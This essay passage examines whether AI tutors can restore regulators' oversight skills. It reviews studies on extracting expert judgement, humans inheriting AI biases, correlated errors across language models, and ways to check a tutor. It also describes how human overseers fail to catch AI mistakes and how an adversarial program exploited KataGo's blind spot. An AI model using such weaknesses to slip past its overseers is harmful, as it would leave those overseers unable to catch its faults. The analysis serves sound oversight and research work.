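The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke argued in *Repairing Credibility* (2012) that the laboratories responded by basing their authority on simulation and other experiments. This suggests that a profession can adapt its judgement instead of simply losing it. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, designers at Livermore later expressed great confidence in the weapons they maintain. They have far better computers than their predecessors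 had in 1958, but their confidence alone doesn't show whether their judgement has survived. The physicist Ray Kidder proposed relying less on designers' judgement by replacing old weapons with identical copies of tested designs. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that truly identical copies are possible, because materials, suppliers and workers all change.

### Relearning from archives alone

The Soviet programme is the closest comparison to novices who have only records and AI. Its scientists were excellent and had almost unlimited political support, but they had no previous experience to draw on and no one who had built a bomb to help them. The documents told them what to build and let them concentrate on plutonium first, so they avoided some of the Americans' parallel efforts, but they still had to do the practical work.

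An inspectorate's archive might help in a similar way. It could show newcomers which questions had exposed problems and which had not, but they would still have to learn how to ask them. They would also get less clear feedback than the bomb designers did. A nuclear test usually makes it clear whether the weapon worked, whereas an inspector who wrongly clears a firm may never find out. Newcomers working from an archive could therefore settle on a standard quite different from their predecessors' without realising it. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise the same problem about archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools, since nobody can be sure that they use the original toolmakers' methods.

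At least one group of regulators has faced a loss of oversight skills for reasons other than AI. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013) describes how Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power left it with far fewer students of nuclear science. The authorities still needed people who could judge the safety of the remaining plants until the last one closed, so they could not put off dealing with the loss of expertise.

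The objection mostly fails for house rules and forgotten steps, because somebody can record them while the experts are still there. If nobody does, newcomers may have to find them by trial and error, as the Iranian engineers did. Learning a bodily skill takes practice on real equipment, unless a sensor makes the skill unnecessary. Few bank examiners or judges depend much on bodily skills, but inspectors of lifts, food and factories do.

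Judgements about what a profession or the public will accept, such as whether an error is material or a fine is proportionate, are the hardest to write down. Past decisions and the written reasons for them can give a learner a good start, but she also needs to see how practitioners handle cases their predecessors never imagined. A small regulator could send trainees to an audit firm or an appeals tribunal where people still make such judgements themselves. This would not work if those bodies had also handed the judgements to AI.

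## Whether AI can recover unspoken knowledge from what experts did

Machine learning gives another reason to doubt the codification objection's assumption that a tutor can pass on only what somebody has put into words. Software learns to recognise faces from labelled photographs, even though nobody can write out a full rule for doing so. An AI system might likewise study thousands of decisions by experienced examiners and learn things they could never have explained in an interview. It could then write this knowledge down for learners or show it to them case by case.

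### Guidance written from experts' decisions

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on mathematics tutoring. It used short exchanges between tutors and young pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Each exchange came with two replies to the mistake, one from the original tutor, who was a novice, and one that an expert teacher would have given. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 320 of these exchanges and listed eight steps that the experts seemed to follow, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

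Other researchers had already used cognitive task analysis to have four expert tutors explain their decisions. The resulting guidance had three steps: work out what kind of error the pupil made, choose a strategy, and identify the purpose of that strategy.

Cho and colleagues then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to each reply to five pupils' mistakes. Most first read one version of the guidance and the rest read none, but everyone saw three examples of expert replies. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers measured how far the novices' average fell short of the experts' on the same mistakes.

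| Guidance the novices read | Average gap to experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any exchanges | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's, written from the exchanges but limited to three steps | 0.463 |
| The experts' own | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's, written freely from the exchanges | −0.088 |

Novices who read the eight steps scored slightly higher than the experts, and 0.517 points higher than novices who read the experts' own guidance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the experts and the novices who read the eight steps runs from −0.784 to 0.607, so the experts may still have been somewhat better.

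The advantage over the experts' guidance was mostly in tone. It was 0.818 points for caring, while the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% of replies from novices given guidance that GPT-4o had written without seeing any exchanges.

That is hardly knowledge that experts can't put into words, since their own guidance also mentioned encouraging the pupil. But the guidance listed it as one of many options, whereas GPT-4o made it the second step, with an instruction that tutors begin with it. The experiment shows that a model can identify a habit that experts underemphasise and turn it into an instruction that beginners can follow. This would be useful to an agency, but it is closer to recovering a surgeon's forgotten step than the clues a doctor uses to recognise a disease.

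There is also reason to be cautious about the scores. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). When GPT-4o wrote replies using the eight steps, it outscored the experts by 0.675 points. Its replies may have been better, or the scoring may favour the encouraging phrases that the steps call for. No pupil read the replies, so nobody knows which would have taught the most. The novices also wrote theirs soon after reading the guidance, so the study doesn't show how much they would have remembered a month later.

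One comparison suggests that the exchanges supplied something specific to teaching mathematics. When GPT-4o used general tips for tutors from two university websites, its replies scored about as well overall but 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. The strength of the model also matters, since Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, gained nothing from studying the exchanges. GPT-4o is well behind today's models, so repeating the experiment with one of them might recover more.

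In *A randomised controlled trial to test the effectiveness of decision training*, Harries, Unsworth and colleagues (2018) used ordinary statistics to recover experts' judgement in a job much closer to oversight. Occupational therapists in several countries assess whether older or disabled people are fit to drive. Forty-five experienced assessors judged 64 invented cases that varied in 12 factors, such as how well the person handled the car. Their recommendations ranged from cancelling the licence to leaving it unrestricted. A regression then estimated how much each factor influenced the recommendations, which it can do even if the assessors don't know how they weigh the factors. Seven of the 12 mattered, above all whether the driving instructor had needed to intervene.

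The researchers turned the results into online training and tested it on occupational therapy students, 166 of whom finished. Before the training, the students were about a third of a point more lenient than the experts on a four-point scale. Afterward, the trained students' average difference from the experts was close to zero, while an untrained group had not changed. But the training did not make students significantly better at telling fit drivers from unfit ones. Given one of each, trained students would have rated the unfit driver as less fit about 81% of the time, compared with about 80% for untrained students.

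The students had learned how strict the experts were, but had not learned to see what the experts saw. Inspectors trained this way might catch more bad firms only by also accusing more good firms.

*Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse* is a similar trial, relevant because people who steal from the elderly try to hide it. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* reports that the training had a positive effect. However, the trial measured success by how closely the novices' ratings followed the experts'. If the experts share a blind spot, novices who acquire it will score higher.

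### Learning from suggestions during the work

People can also absorb experts' habits from an AI system without reading a list of steps. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a business software company. The company gradually gave some of them an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested replies during text chats with customers. Its makers trained it on past conversations labelled with results, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to the best agents' conversations. The assistant could therefore pick up good habits that nobody had written down as rules.

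Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. New agents who had it from the start were solving about 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that took those without it eight to ten months to reach. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the most skilled ones.

These figures describe assisted work, because the agents had suggestions on their screens, so they don't show that an agency could train examiners to work unaided four times as fast. Outages provide better evidence of learning, such as one in September 2020 when an engineer crashed the assistant during a test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had been using the assistant finished their chats 15% to 25% faster during outages than before they had it. After one month of use, they were barely faster without it, but after three months the gain was noticeable.

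Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month were faster during outages; those who had often ignored them were not, however long they had had access to the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying replies they would not have thought of and seeing how customers reacted.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people who asked AI for answers learned less. Feedback may explain the difference. A support agent who sends a suggested reply soon sees whether it helped, and has to continue the conversation either way. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem can move on without thinking about it again. If so, an examiner might learn from an assistant's suggested questions by putting them to a risk manager herself, but not from only approving a finished report.

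The outage result is weaker evidence than the main figures. Outages were rare and may have coincided with different kinds of questions. The agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them may have been keener to learn. Most importantly, the outage data covered only how long each chat lasted, so an agent who had learned to diagnose faults would look the same as one who had learned to rush customers, and rushing would do harm in an inspection. Since outages lasted a few hours at most, they cannot show how much skill would remain after months without the assistant.

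Apart from the assistant, the agents also had limited coaching. Managers coached each agent once a week but could review only a few conversations, and they often pointed out a poor performance figure without explaining how to improve it. Examiners who already work beside an attentive senior colleague would probably gain less from such an assistant.

### Preserving expertise in hazardous work

*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system for preserving what experienced engineers know in the energy sector, where mistakes can kill people and many of these engineers are close to retirement. Experts would give interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while working on real or simulated problems. A language model would extract their rules of thumb and warning signs from the recordings and from old reports and emails. After the experts had checked the results, colleagues could question a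 chatbot that cites its sources.

Cervera aims to shorten the training of newcomers by more than 20% but has not yet tested the system on anyone. The system would draw on some records of past work but depend heavily on what experts can say. Cervera acknowledges that it would capture less from experts who explain themselves poorly and would miss knowledge that belongs to a team. It would also work by answering questions, so a newcomer who didn't know what to ask would get little from it.

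Some other companies have gone further, using generative AI to give novices abilities that might otherwise take years to acquire. Armstrong and Shah (2026) describe them in *Humans in the Loop*, which summarises three years of MIT research on more than fifty companies. They too warn that workers may not retain what they do with AI, and suggest that employers insert random errors into the AI's output to see whether staff notice. An agency could use the same method to test its examiners.

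Firefighters have used ShadowBox training, which demands more of the learner. It grew out of a 2008 master's project by Neil Hintze, a New York fire chief. A trainee follows an incident that stops at several decision points. At each one she chooses what to do and explains why, then sees what experienced officers chose and why. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method, reports that newly promoted officers who trained on material from 14 veterans came closer to experts' reasoning than a matched control group did. Police and soldiers later used the method to learn how to get civilians to cooperate voluntarily.

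With ShadowBox, experts only have to say what they noticed in one case, which is easier than producing a complete list of rules. The learner builds her own sense of what matters from many cases. A tutor could use AI to find suitable cases in an agency's files and to simulate what might have followed from a different choice, but this would be an extension of the method and would need testing.

The firefighters' results, like the driving trial's, measure agreement with experts, and the evidence from medicine is even weaker. Tallentire and colleagues ran 36 sessions in Scotland in 2025 in which junior doctors watched and discussed videos of experienced doctors, but evaluated the sessions only through comments from participants and staff. Most of the junior doctors liked the sessions. Staff noticed that the junior doctors criticised an expert on video more freely than they would criticise a colleague's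 performance, and trainee inspectors could benefit from that kind of practice.

The blog Nintil proposes a more ambitious version, as an untested hypothesis, in which learners would study a large library of experts at work, with context and some commentary. Its example is chess, where players can learn from enormous collections of puzzles and master games. A few have become grandmasters without a coach, but reaching that level still takes years. A library of cases can spare learners some of the wait for cases to arise, but they may still need a great deal of practice.

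### What an archive of inspections leaves out

The support company had almost ideal records for training an AI system. Each chat contained everything the agent and the customer had said, and the company usually knew whether the agent had solved the problem. An inspection file contains much less. It may record that an examiner questioned a risk manager and was not satisfied, but not the pause that made the examiner suspicious, so a model trained on the file could not learn from that pause. Agencies could record interviews in future, although people might then speak less openly.

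Serious faults are also rare, so an AI may have few examples to learn from. The support assistant helped most with moderately uncommon questions, cutting the time they took by about 14%, probably because individual agents had seen few of them but the training data included enough. It cut the time for the rarest questions by about 11%, and made no suggestion when it had too little data. A bank regulator may have only a handful of large trading frauds in its files. It could pool records with regulators abroad, but even the combined files might contain too few frauds of any one kind.

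A bigger problem is that inspectors often never learn what they missed. Suppose 200 firms in an archive were hiding a serious fault and inspectors caught 120 of them. A model that copied the inspectors perfectly would pass firms like the other 80, and a tutor built on it would mark a trainee wrong for suspecting them.

For the same reason, an agency would struggle to identify the experts it should learn from. The support company could count solved problems and give more weight to the best agents' chats, but an inspectorate that ranked inspectors by the number of faults they reported might only identify those who had visited the worst firms.

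Some of what experienced people do is bad practice. Harries and colleagues cite an audit by an Australian licensing authority, which found that some assessors had passed drivers even though the instructor had needed to intervene. The profession's standards treat such an intervention as an automatic fail. A model trained on those decisions could learn the assessors' leniency along with their skill.

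Firms also adapt to what inspectors look for, whereas few support customers try to deceive the agent. If a bank learns that examiners distrust risk reports that look too tidy, it can make its reports messier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the software in their study was fairly stable, and that in faster-changing work an AI system could hold back learning by promoting outdated practices from its training data. Agencies would have to keep adding new cases from people who could still investigate without the system.

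Recovering unspoken knowledge from experts' records becomes difficult once AI does most of the work. When an examiner approves an AI draft without changing it, the file records the system's conclusions under her signature. An AI tutor trained on such files would teach novices the earlier system's conclusions, including any errors, while appearing to draw on human experience.

The support company shows how an archive can start to fill with such material. Its best agents gained little from the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly, but they followed more of its suggestions over time, as other agents did. The company used their chats to train the assistant, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions would have fewer original solutions to learn from. They found no decline during the study. Agents who received a later version improved as much in their first month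 as those who received an earlier one. But most of the rollout took only a few months, and the agents still wrote many of their own replies.

An agency could soon lose its records of work done without AI. If it deletes files after ten years and began using AI drafts six years ago, it has four years of those records left, and they will all be gone in another four. The agency should keep those files and, in new ones, mark what the AI wrote and what the examiner changed. The examiner's changes could be especially useful for training because they show where an expert disagreed with the system.

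### Known answers and new situations

Brookings argues that results like the support company's reveal little about expert judgement, because customer support is mostly information retrieval. On this view, the AI finds an answer that already exists and gives it to people who don't know it, but expertise matters most where no answer exists yet, as when a doctor meets an unusual illness or a lawyer argues a case unlike any the courts have seen. An examiner faces the same difficulty when a bank invents a new product.

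As evidence, Brookings cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one it could not solve, consultants who used it did about 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't. They followed its confident answers because they didn't know enough to spot the errors.

That experiment used GPT-4 in 2023, and AI can now do many things that GPT-4 could not. The warning about people who cannot spot errors remains relevant, however capable AI becomes. But the 19-point figure comes from consultants who used AI as they worked, not from people who were trained by AI and then worked alone. It shows the danger of depending on an assistant, but it is weak evidence about whether a tutor could teach judgement.

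Brookings' own account of expertise leaves room for such a tutor. Brookings says experts develop judgement by working through cases unaided, making mistakes and being corrected. A tutor could use old cases for this. It could hide the outcome of a past inspection, have the learner commit to a view and then show her what the experts did. The objection is therefore much stronger against an assistant that supplies the experts' answers than against a tutor that withholds them until the learner has given her own.

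It is harder to say whether judgement learned from old cases carries over to new situations. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) provides some evidence from a computer game. Players ran a virtual kitchen and tried to finish a set of orders quickly by assigning tasks to workers with different abilities. An algorithm worked out a very good strategy and compared it with records of how people played. It then searched for the single tip, of the form "if this is the situation, do that", that would most improve people's results if they followed it and otherwise played as before.

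In one version of the game, the chef left after two rounds, so players had to abandon much of what they had just learned. Players who received a tip did better than those who received none, and with experience they also found improvements that were not in the tip. This suggests that people can build on a machine-extracted rule instead of just following it.

However, the researchers had produced that tip specifically for the kitchen without a chef, so the players were not applying an old lesson to a new problem. The game also had a clear measure of success, which let the algorithm identify good play. An agency facing an unfamiliar financial product would have neither a tailored tip nor a clear measure of success.

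Rules that fit past cases for the wrong reasons can also fail in new situations. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the experts' thinking process but tested only whether its steps improved replies, so the experts may not think in those steps. Suppose examiners looked harder at banks that sent their documents late because those banks had often just lost their risk staff, but a model finds only the link with lateness. Its rule will stop working once banks use AI to send everything on time, whereas an examiner who knows the reason will still ask who has left. An agency should therefore show the model's rules to the veterans whose decisions it studied, before they leave, and ask them when they would ignore each one.

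## Whether learning from the same AI recreates the dependence

An examiner retrained by an AI tutor might pass an unaided test and still miss the same faults as the AI she oversees, especially if that AI and her tutor run on the same model.

### Three kinds of dependence

The easiest kind of dependence to notice is being unable to work without the tool. Some trials measure this by testing people after taking the AI away, and their results suggest that a well-designed tutor can avoid causing it.

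A person can also learn her standards of judgement from an AI tutor, such as what counts as a serious fault, how much evidence is enough and when to stop looking. Suppose the tutor teaches bank examiners to accept any risk model whose forecasts have held up for two years. An examiner could apply that rule without help for her whole career, and approve models that held up only because those two years were calm. A test taken without the AI would not reveal the problem if its markers used the same rule.

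Finally, an agency may need the supplier to keep teaching, because rules and products change and new staff arrive. An agency that loses access to its supplier as suddenly as the FDA's reviewers lost Claude would have to move its lessons to another model and check them all again. It can reduce this risk by storing the cases and lessons itself, or by using an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers for as long as it likes. But neither step changes the standards its staff have already learned.

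Apprentices have always taken their standards from their teachers. But when ten veterans each train a few people, their blind spots differ, so one veteran's pupil may catch what another's misses. A single AI tutor gives everyone the same blind spots. The agency also has no particular reason to expect the veterans' blind spots to match those of the AI it oversees.

### How shared errors weaken a second check

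An overseer of AI is useful mainly for the faults she catches after the AI has missed them. Suppose the AI misses a proportion *p* of serious faults, and the overseer, working alone, misses a proportion *q*. The proportion that both miss is

both miss = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if she is no more likely to miss a fault when the AI has missed it, and it rises as they miss the same faults more often.

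If an AI misses 5% of serious faults, it misses 50 out of 1,000. An overseer who misses 20% catches 40 of those 50 if her errors are independent of the AI's, so both miss 10, or 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.087, or about 3.6%, so both miss about 36 and she catches only about 14 of the 50. She misses 200 of the 1,000 faults in either case, so she would get the same mark on an ordinary exam.

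A tutor could therefore make an examiner better at finding faults overall but worse at catching the ones the AI misses. The table shows the effect if tutoring halves the share of faults she misses but also makes her errors more like the AI's. The AI misses 5% of faults whether or not she is tutored.

| Share the overseer misses | Correlation with the AI's errors | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.0% |
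| 20% | 0.3 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.5% |

If her errors started out independent of the AI's, the tutoring would help only if the correlation between them stayed below about 0.08. That starting point is unrealistic, because some faults are hard for both people and AI. If the correlation was already 0.2 and tutoring raised it to 0.3, the share of faults that both miss would fall only from 2.7% to 2.5%, so the agency would gain almost no extra protection against the AI's mistakes even though it had paid for a much better examiner.

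### Errors that outlast the AI

Experiments show that people can inherit errors from AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. A majority of one colour meant that the patient was ill. Some volunteers saw a recommendation from a supposed AI with each image. The AI was right on 50 of 60 images but always wrong on those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

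In an experiment with 199 participants, people using the AI got 35% of these images wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. When the first group then worked without the AI, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In another experiment, with 197 participants, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed. Errors on the other types of image stayed close to zero, so the participants had not simply become careless.

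People who had used the AI also applied its mistake to new cases. When they saw images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify, they leaned further towards the AI's usual wrong answer than people who had not used it. An examiner might extend a tutor's mistake about one financial product to similar products.

About 81% of the people in the second experiment had noticed that the AI made mistakes. Half of them had first classified 40 images alone, with few errors, but still got 37% of the critical images wrong once they worked with the AI. This is discouraging for former practitioners, although classifying 40 images is far less practice than 20 years of inspections.

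In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a Harvard dermatologist, called the experimental design "almost flawless" as psychology but said it had very limited implications for physicians, since it involved neither trained professionals nor real diagnostic software. Participants took the unaided test straight after the AI-assisted one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the errors would have lasted a month. Some people may just have needed time to start looking carefully again.

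Trained professionals do follow bad AI advice while they are receiving it. *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, by janbeger, describes a 2026 trial with 44 physicians, all trained in using AI. Their diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with normal AI advice but 73.3% when the researchers planted errors in it. The trial did not test whether the physicians repeated those errors later.

Warnings help somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three more experiments with the same kind of task. In the first, students told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed its bad advice less often than students told nothing. Telling students that 80% were right did not help significantly.

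In the third experiment, some people received a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The experiment also included people who never used the AI. The table shows how often each group got the critical images wrong.

| Group | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Afterwards, the people who had been warned no longer made significantly more errors than those who had never used the AI. But their error rate was still 15%, compared with 6% for those who had never used it, and the study may have been too small to confirm the difference. Both groups with AI estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they did not use this to decide when to ignore it. An agency that warns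 trainees about its AI tutor should therefore tell them which kinds of case it gets wrong, if these are known.

### How the same learning passes on skill

People also pick up good judgement this way. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They gave their own answer before seeing an algorithm's, so they could not copy it. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their own estimates up by about two points.

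The two effects were equally large relative to how much people's answers varied. But the participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more than the biased one. Asking trainees whether a tutor has misled them would therefore be a poor way to find out.

The support agents who worked faster during outages of their AI assistant were likewise those who had followed its suggestions most closely. An agency that encourages trainees to follow an AI tutor closely will probably pass on more of the tutor's skill and more of its errors.

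*Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, describes a trial of an AI model that judged the severity of kidney blockages from ultrasound images. The model's output did not yet affect patients' treatment, but nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard, who oversaw the trial, found that she could predict its conclusions. Over three years, the share of children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%.

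The research team, led by Jethro Kwong, attributed the change to her exposure to the model, but a single clinician without a comparison group is weak evidence of the cause. The hospital regards the change as an improvement, and it may well be one. But fewer scans are better only if the children who missed them did not need them. The change matters for oversight because the person who was supposed to assess the model had begun to make judgments similar to its outputs. The team recommends limiting such exposure, especially where one person provides most of the critical care.

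A tutor trained on human decisions can also exaggerate their faults. Glickman and Sharot had people judge whether groups of faces looked mostly sad or mostly happy. People called 53% of the groups sad, although the true figure was 50%. An AI trained on these answers called 65% of them sad. New participants who worked with that AI called more groups sad over time, reaching 61% by the end, while people who saw other people's answers showed no such increase.

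The exaggeration came from inconsistent training answers. An AI trained on correct answers with a bias of three percentage points toward "sad" reproduced only that bias, but one trained on random answers with the same bias called every group sad. If an inspectorate's past decisions were inconsistent and slightly lenient, a tutor trained on them could be far more lenient than the inspectors were.

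Skilled people may resist adopting an AI's views. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved towards AI models' views after ChatGPT appeared. Their forecasts on 179 questions did move in that direction, but this was because both the forecasters and the models were closer to what eventually happened. Spiro found no significant AI influence beyond that. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and nobody knows how many of the forecasters used AI. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, which would not be true of novices learning from an AI tutor.

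### Whether another company's model would help

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much an agency would gain by buying its tutor from a different company than the one whose AI it oversees. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models could make the problem worse.

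The table directly compares the average correlation between two models' errors in three studies from 2026. *LLMs as a Jury* used reasoning problems, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen) used general knowledge and mathematics questions, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) had models judge which of two answers was better.

| Study | Same company or model family | Different companies or families |
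|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Using a different model made more difference than choosing one from another company, which had little effect in any of the studies. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the correlation was 0.68 when researchers asked the same model the same question again.

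Even so, changing companies could be worthwhile, because a learner picks up only some of her tutor's errors. Suppose the correlation between her errors and the tutor's is 0.3, and her errors resemble those of the AI she oversees only through the tutor. The correlation between her errors and that AI's is then 0.3 times the correlation between the tutor's errors and that AI's. If the tutor is the same model as the AI, the result is 0.3 × 0.68, or about 0.20, and with the miss rates used earlier, she and the AI would both miss 2.8% of serious faults. With another company's tutor, it is 0.3 × 0.47, or about 0.14, and they would both miss 2.2%. This is a useful reduction, but 2.2% is still more than twice the 1% they would both miss if their errors were independent.

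Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). That is more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A learner who switched from one of these models to another would still not have got the right answer to those problems.

The same thing happens with law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but someone would have had to know which one was right each time.

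But models from two suppliers can evidently be independent on some tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation (0.12) between the deviations in Claude's answers and in Gemini's, although most of the other models closely resembled one another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that two models from different families, which were expected to differ, had more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family. An agency would have to measure the overlap on its own kind of case, because the company's name is a poor guide.

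A much weaker model might provide more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they would make poor teachers. They might still be useful for suggesting files to recheck.

### Tutors that guess

Suppliers differ much more in how often their models guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they give a wrong answer to a factual question instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for the number of facts it gets right. In autumn 2026, the firm's figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini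 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two tutors can each answer 70 of a trainee's 100 questions correctly. A tutor that guesses on 59% of the remaining 30 will give about 18 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% will give about one. A veteran might recognise many of the wrong answers, but a novice would have no reason to doubt them. The firm's questions are hard, so a tutor would make fewer mistakes about routine procedures.

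An agency should therefore prefer a tutor that declines questions when it lacks the facts, and send those questions to a human expert. This won't protect trainees from poor standards of judgement, though. If a tutor wrongly treats two calm years as enough evidence, the error doesn't come from a missing fact, and the tutor may answer as confidently as when it is right.

### How to check a tutor without the lost skill

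Checking the tutor seems to require the skill the agency has lost. Someone who cannot review a risk model cannot tell whether lessons about it are sound, and people the tutor has taught will tend to agree with it. A second AI may not help either. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated the less accurate models because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

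Learning from the same AI recreates the dependence if the agency can check the tutor only by judging its lessons. But the agency can also test whether the people the tutor taught find faults, provided it knows from another source where the faults are.

Cases with known outcomes are the most direct way to test whether people tutored by an AI inherit its errors. An agency could plant 1,000 faults in old files, run the AI on them and set aside the 50 or so faults it misses. The agency could then test people who learned from the AI and people who learned from human teachers on the missed faults and on a sample of the caught ones. It needs the second group because some of the missed faults may be hard for everyone. If the AI-tutored group does much worse than the other group on the missed faults but equally well on the caught ones, it has probably inherited the AI's errors.

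Planting faults takes some skill, but it doesn't require the ability to find faults that others have hidden. A programmer can put a known error into a risk model without being a good examiner. However, planted faults may be simpler than real ones, and the AI may have memorized how famous real cases ended. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions because the models had probably already seen the answers.

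Archives from before automation contain judgements made without the AI, as long as the agency has kept them separate from later files that include AI drafts. If the tutor passes many files that earlier inspectors failed, someone should find out why. Comparing their judgements cannot show who was right, and it becomes less useful as the rules change, but it can help a few human experts choose the files most worth their time.

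Human examiners who are retired or from another agency could mark both the trainees' work and the AI tutor's. This takes far fewer people than having humans teach every trainee. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which models share mistakes, and used 100 in some of their tests. Two or three visiting examiners could produce that many verdicts in a few months. They should not have spent years working with the same AI, and they should write down their verdicts before seeing the tutor's.

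Testing trainees without the AI shows whether they can work alone. If examiners also don't know who taught each trainee, they can't favour one method of teaching. But the marking scheme has to come from a source other than the tutor to reveal whether trainees have adopted the tutor's standards. Otherwise, any errors they learned from it will be marked as correct.

**Machine-checked proofs** need almost no human judgement for the few questions they suit. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. An agency could use one to confirm that a trading program can never exceed a certain limit, though someone would still have to check that the formal statement matches the regulation's meaning. The method can't establish whether a bank treats its customers fairly, because nobody can define that formally.

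### What chess and Go players learned

Chess and Go are the best examples of people learning from AI that is better than they are. In both games, the rules determine who wins, regardless of how the AI rated the moves.

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported on an analysis of 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, which found that professionals' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier novel moves. This suggests that players did more than memorise the programs' openings. But the researchers used an AI to judge the moves, so they could not have detected a mistake that players learned from AI if the judging program made it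 too.

A study of chess avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns players' performance in games. In 2023 Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka used the gradual spread of early chess computers to estimate how much players gained from training with them. The computers helped by standing in for scarce human training partners, but players who trained with them did not learn to exploit the mistakes that human opponents typically make. An examiner who practises only on simulated risk managers might likewise miss the typical evasions of real ones.

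Go programs also shared a serious blind spot. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games by causing KataGo to blunder. One of its methods was to slowly surround a large ring of stones, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. The method also worked against other leading Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned it and in 2023 beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

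Human players would generally notice such a threat. Many had studied with these programs for years but had apparently not picked up this error, perhaps because they had learned the basics from people and kept playing against people. An agency could do the same by having people teach trainees the basics before they use the tutor, and by continuing to test trainees against human opponents, such as former bank staff who try to hide faults from them. It could also pay specialists to search for the tutor's blind spots, since years of ordinary use by skilled players had not exposed KataGo's.

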